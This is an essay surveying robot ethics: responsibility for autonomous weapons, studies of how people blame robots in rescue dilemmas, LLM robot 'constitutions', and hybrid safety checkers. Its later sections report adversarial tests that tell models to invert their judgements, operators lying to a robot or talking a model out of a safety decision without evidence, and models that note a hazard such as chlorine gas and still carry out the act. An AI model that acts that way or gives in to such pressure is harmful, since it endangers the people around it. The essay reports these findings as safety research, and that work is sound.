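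The programmers warned the army that the weapon might choose wrongly, and they could not predict what it would learn, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander sent the weapon but didn't control its choice. Blaming the machine makes sense only if people can punish it, and Sparrow thinks this requires that it can suffer in a way that moves us. A machine like that would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would spare nobody. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He also thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it.

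Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who has enough independence to escape his commander's control but not enough to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings they committed. It is negligent to give a dangerous job to a person or machine that isn't competent to do it. This is a good answer to Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the commander controlled whether to send the weapon even if he didn't control what it did afterward.

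Simpson and Müller compare the remaining cases, in which everyone took proper care, to a bridge that collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. If the engineers built the bridge to the right standard, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would allow armed robots provided that the robots put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk is as low as technology allows.

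It matters who counts as a non-combatant. Suppose a human force would wrongly kill ten civilians and two surrendering soldiers in a campaign, and robots would kill four civilians and six surrendering soldiers. The total falls from twelve to ten, but the danger to soldiers who surrender triples. Simpson and Müller object to policies that save lives overall by putting a minority at greater risk. To be consistent, they should require robots to be safer for surrendering soldiers too, which again raises the problem of recognizing surrender.

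The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing the robot itself, the option Sparrow found hardest to take seriously. It imagines future robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong and its seriousness and changes how the robot evaluates later actions. Arkin's guilt total is a crude early version of this. The essay argues that a robot that responded to blame in this way would deserve blame, and that people could express condemnation by disabling or destroying it. This punishment would be easier to justify because the robot could not feel pain.

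The essay objects that Simpson and Müller's standard would also excuse a war crime by a well-trained human soldier if soldiers like him were safe enough on average. But a soldier can answer for what he does, and the dispute is about whether a robot can. The essay accepts their standard for current and near-future weapons.

Retraining a robot after an atrocity would be sensible, like recalling a car with bad brakes, but it wouldn't give the victims' relatives what Sparrow thinks they are entitled to. A robot that reasoned in logic might be able to give its reasons for the attack, but a person would still have to accept responsibility for sending it.

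The essay also cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told people that they had lost a game. Researchers were secretly controlling it, yet 65% of the participants held the robot at least partly accountable. People may be just as ready to blame an armed robot for its operator's decisions, especially when they read in headlines that the robot took the prisoners.

In the Ukrainian captures, the operators and their commanders would have had to answer for any unlawful killing. But Sparrow warned in 2007 that a person who makes the final decision may rely on a computer's judgement of what the target is. If the targeting software in a robot like DevDroid's marked a surrendering man as a threat and the operator fired, a court would have to ask how carefully the operator had looked at the picture.

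### When the prisoner is a machine

The rules on surrender and detention protect people, so they did not apply to Robert's prisoner, the sparkbot, which was a machine. Sparrow thinks there is presumably no duty to spare a machine that "surrenders" unless human lives are directly at stake. An army that captures an enemy robot may use it, take it apart or blow it up. Robert did wrong only because it had orders to hold the sparkbot. If its commander had ordered it to destroy the sparkbot instead, nobody would have committed a crime against a prisoner.

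The demonstration with Robert therefore left out most of what makes detention difficult. Robert didn't have to work out whether its prisoner was surrendering, treat the prisoner's wounds or find the prisoner water. Testing any of this would have required a human prisoner, or at least a proxy human.

Machines now fight each other on the battlefield. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the attack. A drone operator could lawfully keep hitting a robot that had stopped moving, but doing the same to a soldier who had collapsed from his wounds would be a war crime.

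Before treating a target as only a machine, an operator or robot has to find out whether anyone is in or on it. Sparrow notes that a robotic tank may look just like a crewed one. Ground robots in Ukraine also evacuate the wounded, and at least one has carried a prisoner.

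## What people think a robot should do in a rescue dilemma

Arkin took most of his robot's rules from the laws of war, and the Bristol researchers drew on Asimov, but neither source settles which of two injured people a robot should rescue first. Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz, partners in the Office of Naval Research project, looked to ordinary people's views for an answer.

*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) gives the example of a robot at a wrecked nuclear plant, where radiation limits how long it can work. It may have to choose between a badly injured worker far away and a less badly injured one nearby. Designers could set its priorities in advance, but they would need to know which priorities people would accept. Copying the rules for human rescuers might not work, because people may expect something different from a machine.

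### The runaway mine train

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports the first direct comparison of moral judgements about humans and robots, based on two online experiments with 316 participants. In the story, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and is about to hit a wall. Switching the train onto a side rail would slow it down and save them, but kill a miner who is working there in a headset and can't hear it coming. Some participants read that a repairman was at the switch, while others read that it was "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot".

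The researchers asked about the rule, which was whether switching the train is permissible. They also asked about what the repairman or robot actually did: whether it was morally wrong, and how much blame he or it deserved. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, give these figures for wrongness, from the second experiment, and for blame, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Switched the train | Did not switch it |
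|---|---|---|
| Repairman: "morally wrong" | 49% | 15% |
| Robot: "morally wrong" | 13% | 30% |
| Repairman: average blame | 60 | 12 |
| Robot: average blame | 40 | 29 |

Participants blamed the repairman much more for killing one miner than for letting four die. More of them objected to the robot doing nothing than to the repairman doing nothing, and the difference in blame between the two choices was much smaller for the robot.

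The question about the rule itself gave weaker evidence that people hold robots to a different rule. In the first experiment, 73.5% of participants would permit the robot to switch the train and 65.4% would permit the repairman to. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed those 127 people's answers and found that a gap this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time if people held both to the same rule.

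### Similar rules, different blame

Most later studies in the United States found no difference between the rule people apply to a robot and the one they apply to a human. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, presented the mining story to 1,002 American adults in August 2025, and the approval rates for the repairman and the robot were within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. Komatsu and colleagues tested the story in Japan, then tested a harder version in both Japan and the United States. In the harder version, the repairman or robot can stop the train by opening a chute that drops a loaded cart onto the track, but a miner standing behind the cart will fall with it and die.

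| Story and participants | Human may act | Robot may act |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, US (Malle and colleagues) | 65.4% | 73.5% |
| Switch, Japan (Komatsu and colleagues) | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| Chute, Japan (Komatsu and colleagues) | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| Chute, US (Komatsu and colleagues) | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Switch, US (Chen and Xie) | 71.1% | 71.1% |

Only the Japanese samples gave the robot clearly more latitude. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this. Their theory was that people in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life and so find it harder to accept sacrificing someone, while a robot has no such relationships. They don't report testing that theory directly.

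The difference in blame held up better in later studies. In the chute experiment, people blamed the robot and the human about equally for opening the chute (42.4 and 41.2 points), but they blamed the robot more for leaving it shut (23.7 and 14.3). The pattern was similar in both countries, although the American sample was too small to establish it alone. Komatsu and colleagues also cite a series of US studies, with more than 3,000 participants, that found a small average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. According to Chen and Xie, thirteen studies published by Malle's group in 2025 also found that people apply similar rules to humans and robots in such dilemmas but blame humans less for doing nothing.

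A likely explanation is that people can easily imagine why a man would hesitate to kill someone, so they make allowances for him, but they find a robot's reluctance harder to imagine. If that is right, a designer can't avoid the extra blame by giving the robot the rule a human repairman follows, because people may still blame the robot more for making the same choice.

Some participants refused to blame a robot, writing that it had no moral compass or that its programmers were responsible. Among participants who read about a robot in the chute experiment, 25.1% of Americans and 18.7% of Japanese rejected it as a target of moral judgement. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, so the averages describe only people who accept a robot as a moral agent.

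### Pictures and wording

The 2015 participants were given only a phrase and had to picture the robot themselves. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz added drawings of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, a stationary AI system or a human, and ran three experiments.

In the first study, with 633 participants, people blamed the human more for switching the train (47.9) than for leaving it alone (27.8). They blamed the mechanical robot more for leaving it alone (31.4) than for switching it (24.0). The story about the humanoid robot was word for word the same as the one about the mechanical robot, but people blamed the humanoid robot more for switching the train, as they did the human. This suggests that a designer could change how people morally judge a robot by giving it a face.

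The evidence for that is weak. The direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant. The second experiment, with 941 participants, failed to reproduce the result, and people blamed the mechanical robot more for acting than for not acting, just as they did the human. The third, with 423 participants and a version of the chute story, pointed in the same direction as the first but narrowly missed significance for the illustrated mechanical robot. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality* reports a University of Helsinki project in which people rated a humanoid robot's decision as less ethical than the same decision by a human or a traditional-looking robot, whereas in Malle and Scheutz's experiments people judged the humanoid much as they judged the human.

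Small changes in wording had at least as much effect. In the first of the three experiments, half the participants read about whether to switch the train "onto the side rail" and half about whether to direct it "toward the single miner". The two phrases describe the same act, but the difference in blame between the human and the mechanical robot appeared only with the first phrase.

Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story so that hitting the lone miner slows the train, which makes his death a means of saving the others. Among 199 participants, 36% thought it wrong to switch the train and 16% thought it wrong not to, with no difference between judgments of the human and the robot. Scheutz and Malle suggest that the difference disappears when the killing is a means. But their version also used the phrase "toward the single miner", which may have been enough to remove the difference.

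The result also fits poorly with the doctrine of double effect, which forbids harm as a means but can permit it as a side effect. In the mine scenario, about 30% of people had objected when the death was a side effect, and making it a means raised that share by only about six percentage points.

### A pilot, a drone and a child

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, moved the comparison to war with a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders and their lawyers have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the blast would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system launches the missile or cancels the strike.

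When asked what each should do, 83.0% of people said the pilot should launch, 83.1% said the AI should and 80.0% said the drone should. Blame again differed, but this time people blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling and less for launching. This pattern appeared in the first study, of 720 people, and in a second study of 549, which compared the pilot only with the AI.

So people don't always blame machines more for inaction. Malle and colleagues think the difference depends on which excuses people accept. The pilot belongs to a chain of command, so he can say he was following orders if he launches, but he goes against an approved decision if he cancels. People seem to think of a machine as outside that chain. The same idea fits the mine, where the repairman's reluctance to kill gives him an excuse for doing nothing.

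A third study tested this by changing how independent each agent seemed. When the drone was described as "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot was too small to detect. Giving the pilot full authority to decide cut the extra blame he got for cancelling from over 20 points to 8.5, though the reduction fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers tentatively conclude that people will judge a robot as they would a human only if it has an explicit place in a team and its hierarchy.

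The researchers excluded participants who denied that a machine could be a moral agent. This removed 29% of those who read about the AI in the first study and 51% of those who read about the drone, an autonomous weapon.

### When every choice is a rescue

In the mine, the robot can save people only by killing someone. With the two proxy humans in Bristol, the robot instead had to choose whom to save, and its choice harmed nobody. The closest match to the Bristol problem is a set of studies about an accident at sea, in which a rescuer can save either the two drunk people who caused the accident or one innocent victim.

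*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, who thought better of a robot that saved one innocent person than of one that saved two culpable people. A web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result. But people accepted either choice from human lifeguards, according to the summary of the finding in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*.

This goes against the common idea that people want robots to save the greatest number. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments and concludes that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. In the rescue at sea, however, people preferred the robot with the worse outcome, at least as measured by lives saved. A consequence engine that adds up the harm to all humans would save the drunk pair, and people would disapprove.

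Other recent findings are also mixed. In eight experiments with 5,837 participants, people approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's (*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, 2025). Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. A designer who wants to know how people will judge a robot medic would do better to test a story about one than to extrapolate from stories about miners.

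### From survey answers to a robot's code

All these studies measure reactions to a few paragraphs of text, mostly from online participants paid about half a dollar for a few minutes' work. The stories also remove the uncertainty that makes rescue difficult. The repair robot recognises that the four will die and that the switch will save them, whereas the Bristol robot had to estimate where its proxy humans were going. Someone who approves of using the switch when the outcome is certain may not approve of a robot that kills a miner because its simulation predicts a crash.

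Even a perfect survey would leave the designer with a choice. In the chute story, 50.6% of the Japanese participants, about 163 of 322, would let the robot act. If two of them had changed their minds, there would have been no majority for a robot to follow. A large majority can also be wrong. Most people may prefer a robot to rescue the innocent before the guilty, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first, so a military robot medic that treated the wounded in order of fault would violate it.

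Individual answers can also be a problem for standard deontic logic (SDL). Chen and Xie asked both whether switching the train was permissible and whether it should happen, and 89 of their 1,002 participants said that it was impermissible but should happen. Chen and Xie suggest that for these people the duty to save four lives outweighs the ban on killing without cancelling it. That belief is reasonable, but SDL can't represent this kind of conflict.

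The main finding is that support for switching the train fell when participants read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. In the two further groups given this version, 61.8% thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train and 62.9% thought it permissible for the engineers to program it that way, compared with 71.1% when the story didn't include programmers. Perhaps people mind turning one tragic choice into a standing policy, or handing such a choice to a machine at all. Most participants still approved, but since every real robot has programmers, the lower figures are probably the better guide to how people would react to one.

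The researchers use their averages to learn what people expect of robots, not to establish moral truths. Komatsu and colleagues write that they use dilemmas to find out which norms designers should build into robots, not which philosophical theory people favour, and that trust in robots will depend on how people judge their decisions. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), Malle and Scheutz expect ordinary people to decide whether a machine's life-and-death choices are acceptable. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* also points out that people can predict one another much better when they know their community's norms. A robot that works beside people has to know what they expect of it and of each other, whether or not those expectations are right.

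That is a good argument for giving a robot knowledge of people's norms, but it doesn't show that the robot should always act on them. DCEC has separate formulas for "the robot believes that its teammates believe it ought to switch the train" and "the robot ought to switch the train", and no rule for deriving the second from the first. A survey can help a robot predict what its teammates believe it ought to do. A robot medic could then foresee that its team will object to what it is about to do, and explain itself before they do.

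## Robots steered by language models and written rules

Engineers can now give a robot its norms in plain English, without turning them into formulas. In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall the remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* because large language models have made it outdated. In this approach, a language model or a vision-language model plans the robot's actions. Its rules are sentences in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. Researchers call such a list of rules a constitution.

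Much of the work comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2024 it wrote its first robot constitution, a set of written rules for AutoRT, a system that uses robots to gather training data. The rules covered safety and the limits of the robot's body, and the language model checked its own plans against them. Sermanet and colleagues thought a handwritten list like this one would miss unusual dangers.

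### From a sentence to a refused action

Software applies a constitution by putting its text at the start of the prompt, followed by a camera image, a description of the robot's job, the instruction, and a question about whether the instruction violates the constitution. The model answers true or false, and can also give a reason, cite the rule and suggest a substitute instruction. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Google model used in most of the laboratory's tests, found that this violated a rule about fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

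The software can also calculate the model's confidence from the probability the model assigns to the word "true". In a live video demonstration, the model gave a 0% chance of a violation for using a knife on a banana and a 92% chance for using it on a hand. In another session, the model forbade cutting the banana on the grounds that bananas are fragile.

An answer of "true" stops a motor only if some part of the robot acts on it. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Google DeepMind's current system, in which a reasoning model watches the room and plans the steps. It passes each step to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns images and words into movements. A refusal has to come from the planner or from a separate check, because action models are poor at refraining from acting. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026)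 examines four approaches to the problem and finds that in all four, the action model does not represent whether anyone has asked it to do anything.

Sermanet and colleagues proposed a "safety brain", a guarded module that would check every instruction the main model sends to the robot's body. It resembles the ethical substrate that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed for the operating system, but it would work with sentences instead of proving theorems. They didn't build the module, but they tested the check on seven dangerous driving commands from an earlier attack on robots run by language models. The model caught all seven with the best constitutions. It also caught all seven with no constitution when the researchers had it reason step by step and warned it about trickery, so checking each instruction may matter more than the written rules.

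Users can manipulate a safety checker that receives their prompts. Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) keep the prompt out of the checker they describe in *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*. The robot's language model sends its commands one way into the box, which only checks whether they follow the rules. In their demonstration, a robot has to put a metal cube, which may be aluminium or uranium, in a shipping container. The system can order a test with a scale or a Geiger counter before it approves the plan, and it silently drops any plan it can't verify.

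### Half a million imagined dangers

The Google DeepMind team generated images of dangerous scenes for its ASIMOV benchmark, since nobody can safely stage thousands of real accidents. The team started with ordinary photographs from robots and head-mounted cameras. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make each scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. For a picture with an added chainsaw, it wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

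Another part of the benchmark consists of questions based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. The whole collection has about 514,000 situations and 2.9 million instructions, nearly all of them for generating rules and training. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions set aside for testing.

A program assembled a constitution by going through the generated rules and adding each one that neither repeated an existing rule nor raised an ethical problem. It could then amend the rules by having a language model invent a situation in which a rule gave the wrong result, rewrite the rule to cover that situation, and repeat the process.

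The researchers tested each constitution in two modes. In normal mode, they asked the model the question. In adversary mode, they also told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to stick to its constitution if it had one. The scores measure how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
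| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The team's headline figure is 84.3%. Most of its lead over the model without a constitution comes from adversary mode, where the researchers told that model to reverse its judgement and gave it no rules. In normal mode the lead is about four percentage points. Even that may overstate the constitutions' benefit, because the researchers asked the model without one whether an instruction was *desirable*, which is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a rule.

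The winning constitution is about 300,000 characters long. Sermanet and colleagues argue that the main advantage of written rules is that people can read and change them, but a hospital manager is unlikely to read that many. Short lists can also raise scores. On the questions about injuries, six generated rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7% to 94.7%, while Asimov's laws lowered it to 87.6%.

### Amending a rule about self-defence

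Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani built a companion test in *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025). They had Gemini recall the key decisions that machines make in 824 films, television series, novels and science books. It produced 9,056 questions, each with several possible answers. Three people labelled the answers to 51 of the questions, and the main scores count only the 189 answers on which all the labels agreed.

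The fictional machines' own decisions matched the human labels 21.2% of the time. Gemini matched them 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with the best-scoring one. In the paper's summary, that best score is attributed to generated constitutions, but in its results table it belongs to Asimov's three laws after one automatic amendment. The same laws scored 45.0% in adversary mode. The most robust constitution, 128 generated rules amended ten times, scored 91.5% and 92.3% in the two modes. The questions were easy, such as whether a defence network should start a nuclear war, and Gemini wrote them from stories it already knew.

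Rules drawn from fiction tend to focus on conflict. The model derived "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense" from *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot". The amending program repeatedly prompted a language model to list the rule's ethical problems and rewrite it. By the fifth amendment, the model had identified self-defence as a loophole for hurting people, and the new version ruled out self-defence "if it poses any risk of harm to a human".

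The new rule fits the law, which gives a robot no right to preserve itself. Taken literally, though, it also forbids a robot to back away from an attacker if a bystander might trip over the robot. It makes no exception for protecting other people, which is the best reason to let a robot use force. Amending the rules doesn't reliably improve them. On the ASIMOV benchmark, five rounds of amendment raised one constitution's average from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. The researchers want people to review every constitution before anyone uses it.

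Google DeepMind's later benchmarks more closely resemble the work of a real robot. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and tests whether a model stays within the limits of a particular machine, such as a ban on lifting more than 20 kg. ASIMOV-Agentic, which the laboratory announced in July 2026, tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe steps, identifies impossible tasks and requests human input in uncertain cases. The launch posts give no scores for this benchmark, but Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new planner halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear.

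### DARPA's programme of the same name

DARPA has a separate programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). According to DARPA (2024), it aims to quantify how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. The programme does not develop weapons or algorithms for them. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the goal to the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s.

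Seven organisations won contracts: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales, which works with Arizona State University. CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

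The programme was to last 24 months, and its output so far is mostly tools. CoVar's GEARS software lets users design a scenario and examine the conflicts in it. *REBAR* (2026), a DARPA-funded ethical benchmark for autonomous systems, is probably another product of the programme. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) uses a similar test, putting a digital copy of an autonomous weapon through many variations of two battle scenarios and weighing the military advantage of attacking against its ethical obligations. DARPA doesn't appear to have published a rating of any real weapon.

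DARPA counts adherence to the commander's intent among the values to measure. That makes sense for an army, but combining the values into a single score could hide the most important conflict, between what a commander wants and what the law allows. If a weapon promptly obeyed an unlawful order, its gain for following the commander's intent might offset its loss for breaking the law.

### Do good answers predict good behaviour?

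The first ASIMOV benchmark consists of questions, so it doesn't test how a robot acts. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgement don't adequately show whether a model makes safe decisions. Experiments from the autumn of 2026 support their argument.

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five dangerous requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The models refused 73% of the requests in text. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on the controls. Six of them also controlled the grippers of a physical robot, and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

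Some of these failures came from misidentifying objects, as when one model mistook a baby doll for a bag. But the models also did badly in simulation when the prompt listed the objects. On the physical robot, they went ahead with the burner task 174 times, and their output never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion, though their answers do include these hazards when someone asks in text.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, tested one model, GPT-6 Astra, on a small robot arm with instructions such as "put the knife in the toy basket". The model attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials and completed it in four. It failed in the other 11 only because it was clumsy. Grover then showed the model the opening camera frames from the same trials and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless versions.

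Grover's question is close to the one in Google DeepMind's benchmark, so a good benchmark score is decent evidence that a safety brain would give the right answer, but poor evidence about a robot without one. The evidence about safety brains is also limited, because Grover ran the check on recorded frames at the start of the task, not in a moving robot. The check would miss a hazard that appears halfway through.

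The drop isn't universal. In *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), the instructions were innocent and the danger came from the scene. For example, an item meant for the reagent fridge was a *Salmonella* culture. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. The whole rise came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable rise, and GPT-6 Astra, which had reached for the knife every time in Grover's trials, stayed at or below 10%.

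A difference between the two set-ups may explain this. Alt's robot could speak to the operator and stop at any time, while Grover's could stop only by using a command meant for goals that could not be achieved. The tasks differed too, so this is a guess. But if the same model's caution can vary that much between control loops, a score from a chat window can't show how safe a robot is.

Alt's most worrying result is that in 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting, which looks more like weakness of will than ignorance. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into acid makes chlorine gas, decided to pour first and mention the danger afterward, and did so.

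### Letting a model translate and a program check

If a model can recognise a hazard and still go ahead, it makes sense to take the final decision away from it. Several hybrid systems from 2026 use a language model to translate written rules and a stricter program to enforce them.

*LabGuard* (2026) does this for laboratory robots. A model *G* turns a written rule *r* into a formal specification *z*. At each moment *t*, an evaluator *E* compares the specification with the state of the laboratory, *s*, and the action the robot proposes, *a*:

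*G*(*r*) = *z*, and *E*(compile(*z*), *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) = pass, modify or block

Suppose *r* forbids mixing bleach with acid, the records show acid in the beaker, and the robot proposes to pour in bleach. The evaluator blocks the pour, regardless of the planner's reasoning. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) adds checks after each action as well as before it, and halts the robot at any violation. After a halt, the monitor rejects every further action, so the planner can't override the halt.

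Other hybrids put the formal part elsewhere. *EvoPlan* (2026) translates a spoken task into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. It also learns unstated norms by comparing recordings of robots at work with altered versions. This method is promising for habits like keeping a polite distance, but less so for rescue or detention, where there are few recordings and no assurance that the robots in them behaved well. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), a language model writes rules for the scene without seeing the user's instruction, so the user can't influence them. The rules are conditional, so a robot told "never touch a person while holding a knife" can still touch people when its hands are empty. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) draws on deontic logic, citing both a logic in which rules can have exceptions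 and Chisholm's 1963 paper on contrary-to-duty obligations.

All of them depend on translating *r* into *z* correctly. A checker can establish that an action satisfies *z*, but not that *z* means what the person who wrote *r* intended. Arkin's programmers faced the same problem when they turned a ban on attacking cultural property into a ban on attacking anyone near it, although they made that choice themselves.

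### Restraining an injured intruder

Suppose a security robot finds a man who has climbed into a medical warehouse through a broken window. He is bleeding and holding his ribs. The night guard, watching on a camera, tells the robot to pin him down until the police come. The robot's rules are to follow the guard's lawful orders, injure nobody, and get help for anyone who is hurt.

A robot with a language model has an advantage here because it can infer from the man's posture that weight on his chest might kill him, without a written rule about ribs. It might also propose standing in the doorway and calling an ambulance. But Alt found that when a task had a safe alternative, models took it in 55% of cases where they gave a single answer, and in only 29% when they controlled the robot step by step. The two GPT models mostly declined or asked a question instead, which in this case could leave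 the man bleeding on the floor.

The model can explain its decision in words the guard would understand, but the explanation may not reflect what produced the decision. Its behavior isn't guaranteed either, since the same model can act differently in the same scene on different runs. The guard can also persuade it to change its decision without giving it any evidence, for example by saying the man is faking. In Alt's tests, about three quarters of the models' reversals came after a first reassurance that contained no evidence. In the fridge task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reversed its decision this way in nine of ten episodes.

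A robot that reasons in DCEC would handle the guard's claim better. From "he's faking" it would conclude only that the guard believes this, and it would keep the premise that the man is hurt. If its premises also state that pinning an injured person injures him, and that the ban on injury outranks the order, it can prove that it must not pin him, and print the proof. The guarantee covers only people whom the premises describe as injured, so it would not protect a man whose dark shirt hides the blood from the camera. If nobody wrote the premise about pinning, the prover would find no conflict with the order, and the robot would pin the injured man.

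A hybrid seems the best choice for this robot. The vision-language model would detect that the man is hurt and predict what pinning might do to him, and the checker would apply the ranking of the rules. As in the Princeton design, the guard's words should not reach the checker, because his reassurance could otherwise affect its decision through the model's output. The drawback is that the guard may be right, for example if the blood is actually paint.

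The case is harder if the robot notices the injury only when it already has an arm across the man's chest. A monitor that freezes the robot at the first violation would leave him pinned. The robot needs a contrary-to-duty rule: if you are holding someone who is hurt, let go gently and get help. A language model can easily read this rule, while standard deontic logic turns rules like it into contradictions. But designers must also build the rule into the monitor, or it will reject the model's order to let go.

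## Can formal ethical reasoning guide a real robot?

The rule-checker in the warehouse can protect the injured man only if it has the information that he is injured. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Gordon Briggs, a computer scientist at Tufts University, argued that the field had neglected how a robot would get such information. Even with a perfect ethical reasoner, one that gives the right answer to every well-formed question, a robot would still have to turn what it sees and hears into statements the reasoner could use, such as "that soldier is surrendering." If those statements are false, the robot may act wrongly however well it reasons.

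### The red tower

Briggs made the ethics in his test case trivial so that any failure would have to come from something else. A robot is in a room with several towers of soda cans, and its only moral rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody who is absent, and the operator owns the rest. Briggs imagined a series of robots, each designed to fix the previous one's fault.

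| Robot's design | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses any order to knock down the red tower. | He steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. | It drives into the tower. |
| It also knows that driving into a tower topples it, and it believes whatever the operator says. | He says its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. | It drives into the tower. |
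| It trusts its own sensors over the operator's word. | He says the owner has given him the tower. | It drives into the tower. |
| It stops believing the operator once he has given an unethical order. | An honest operator forgets which tower is whose and gives a bad order by mistake. | The tower stands, but the robot won't listen to his explanation. |

The first robot fails because it doesn't work out what its movements will do. One extra rule fixes that case, but not those where the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. Each new ability, such as throwing things or repainting towers, requires more rules. A robot with all of them might spend its time deducing consequences instead of acting. This is a version of the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence of working out which consequences of an action matter without going through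 all the others. Briggs feared that if a weapon stopped to consider millions of ways its operators might be misusing it, policymakers would leave the ethics out.

The other three fail because they misjudge people. Briggs suggested that the robot find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that his order would break it, and still wants the robot to obey. In his sample conversation, the robot objects that going straight would knock down the red tower, and the operator apologises. But a liar can also claim to have made a mistake, so the robot has to judge the operator's honesty from what he says. Briggs compared this to a doctor deciding whether a patient who asks for painkillers is in pain or addicted, and he didn't claim to have a full solution.

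DCEC partly solves this problem. The robot would conclude only that the operator believes what he says, as with the guard who said the intruder was faking, so neither lie would work on it. But a robot can't see who owns a tower. It can learn this only from what people tell it, so if it never accepts anyone's word, it is as useless as the fourth robot. DCEC can express a rule about whom to trust, but somebody has to supply the rule.

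Vision-language models have made perception easier since 2012, because they can often recognise that one tower is about to fall on another. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a symbolic check of the rules, but a hybrid like this still depends on its perception.

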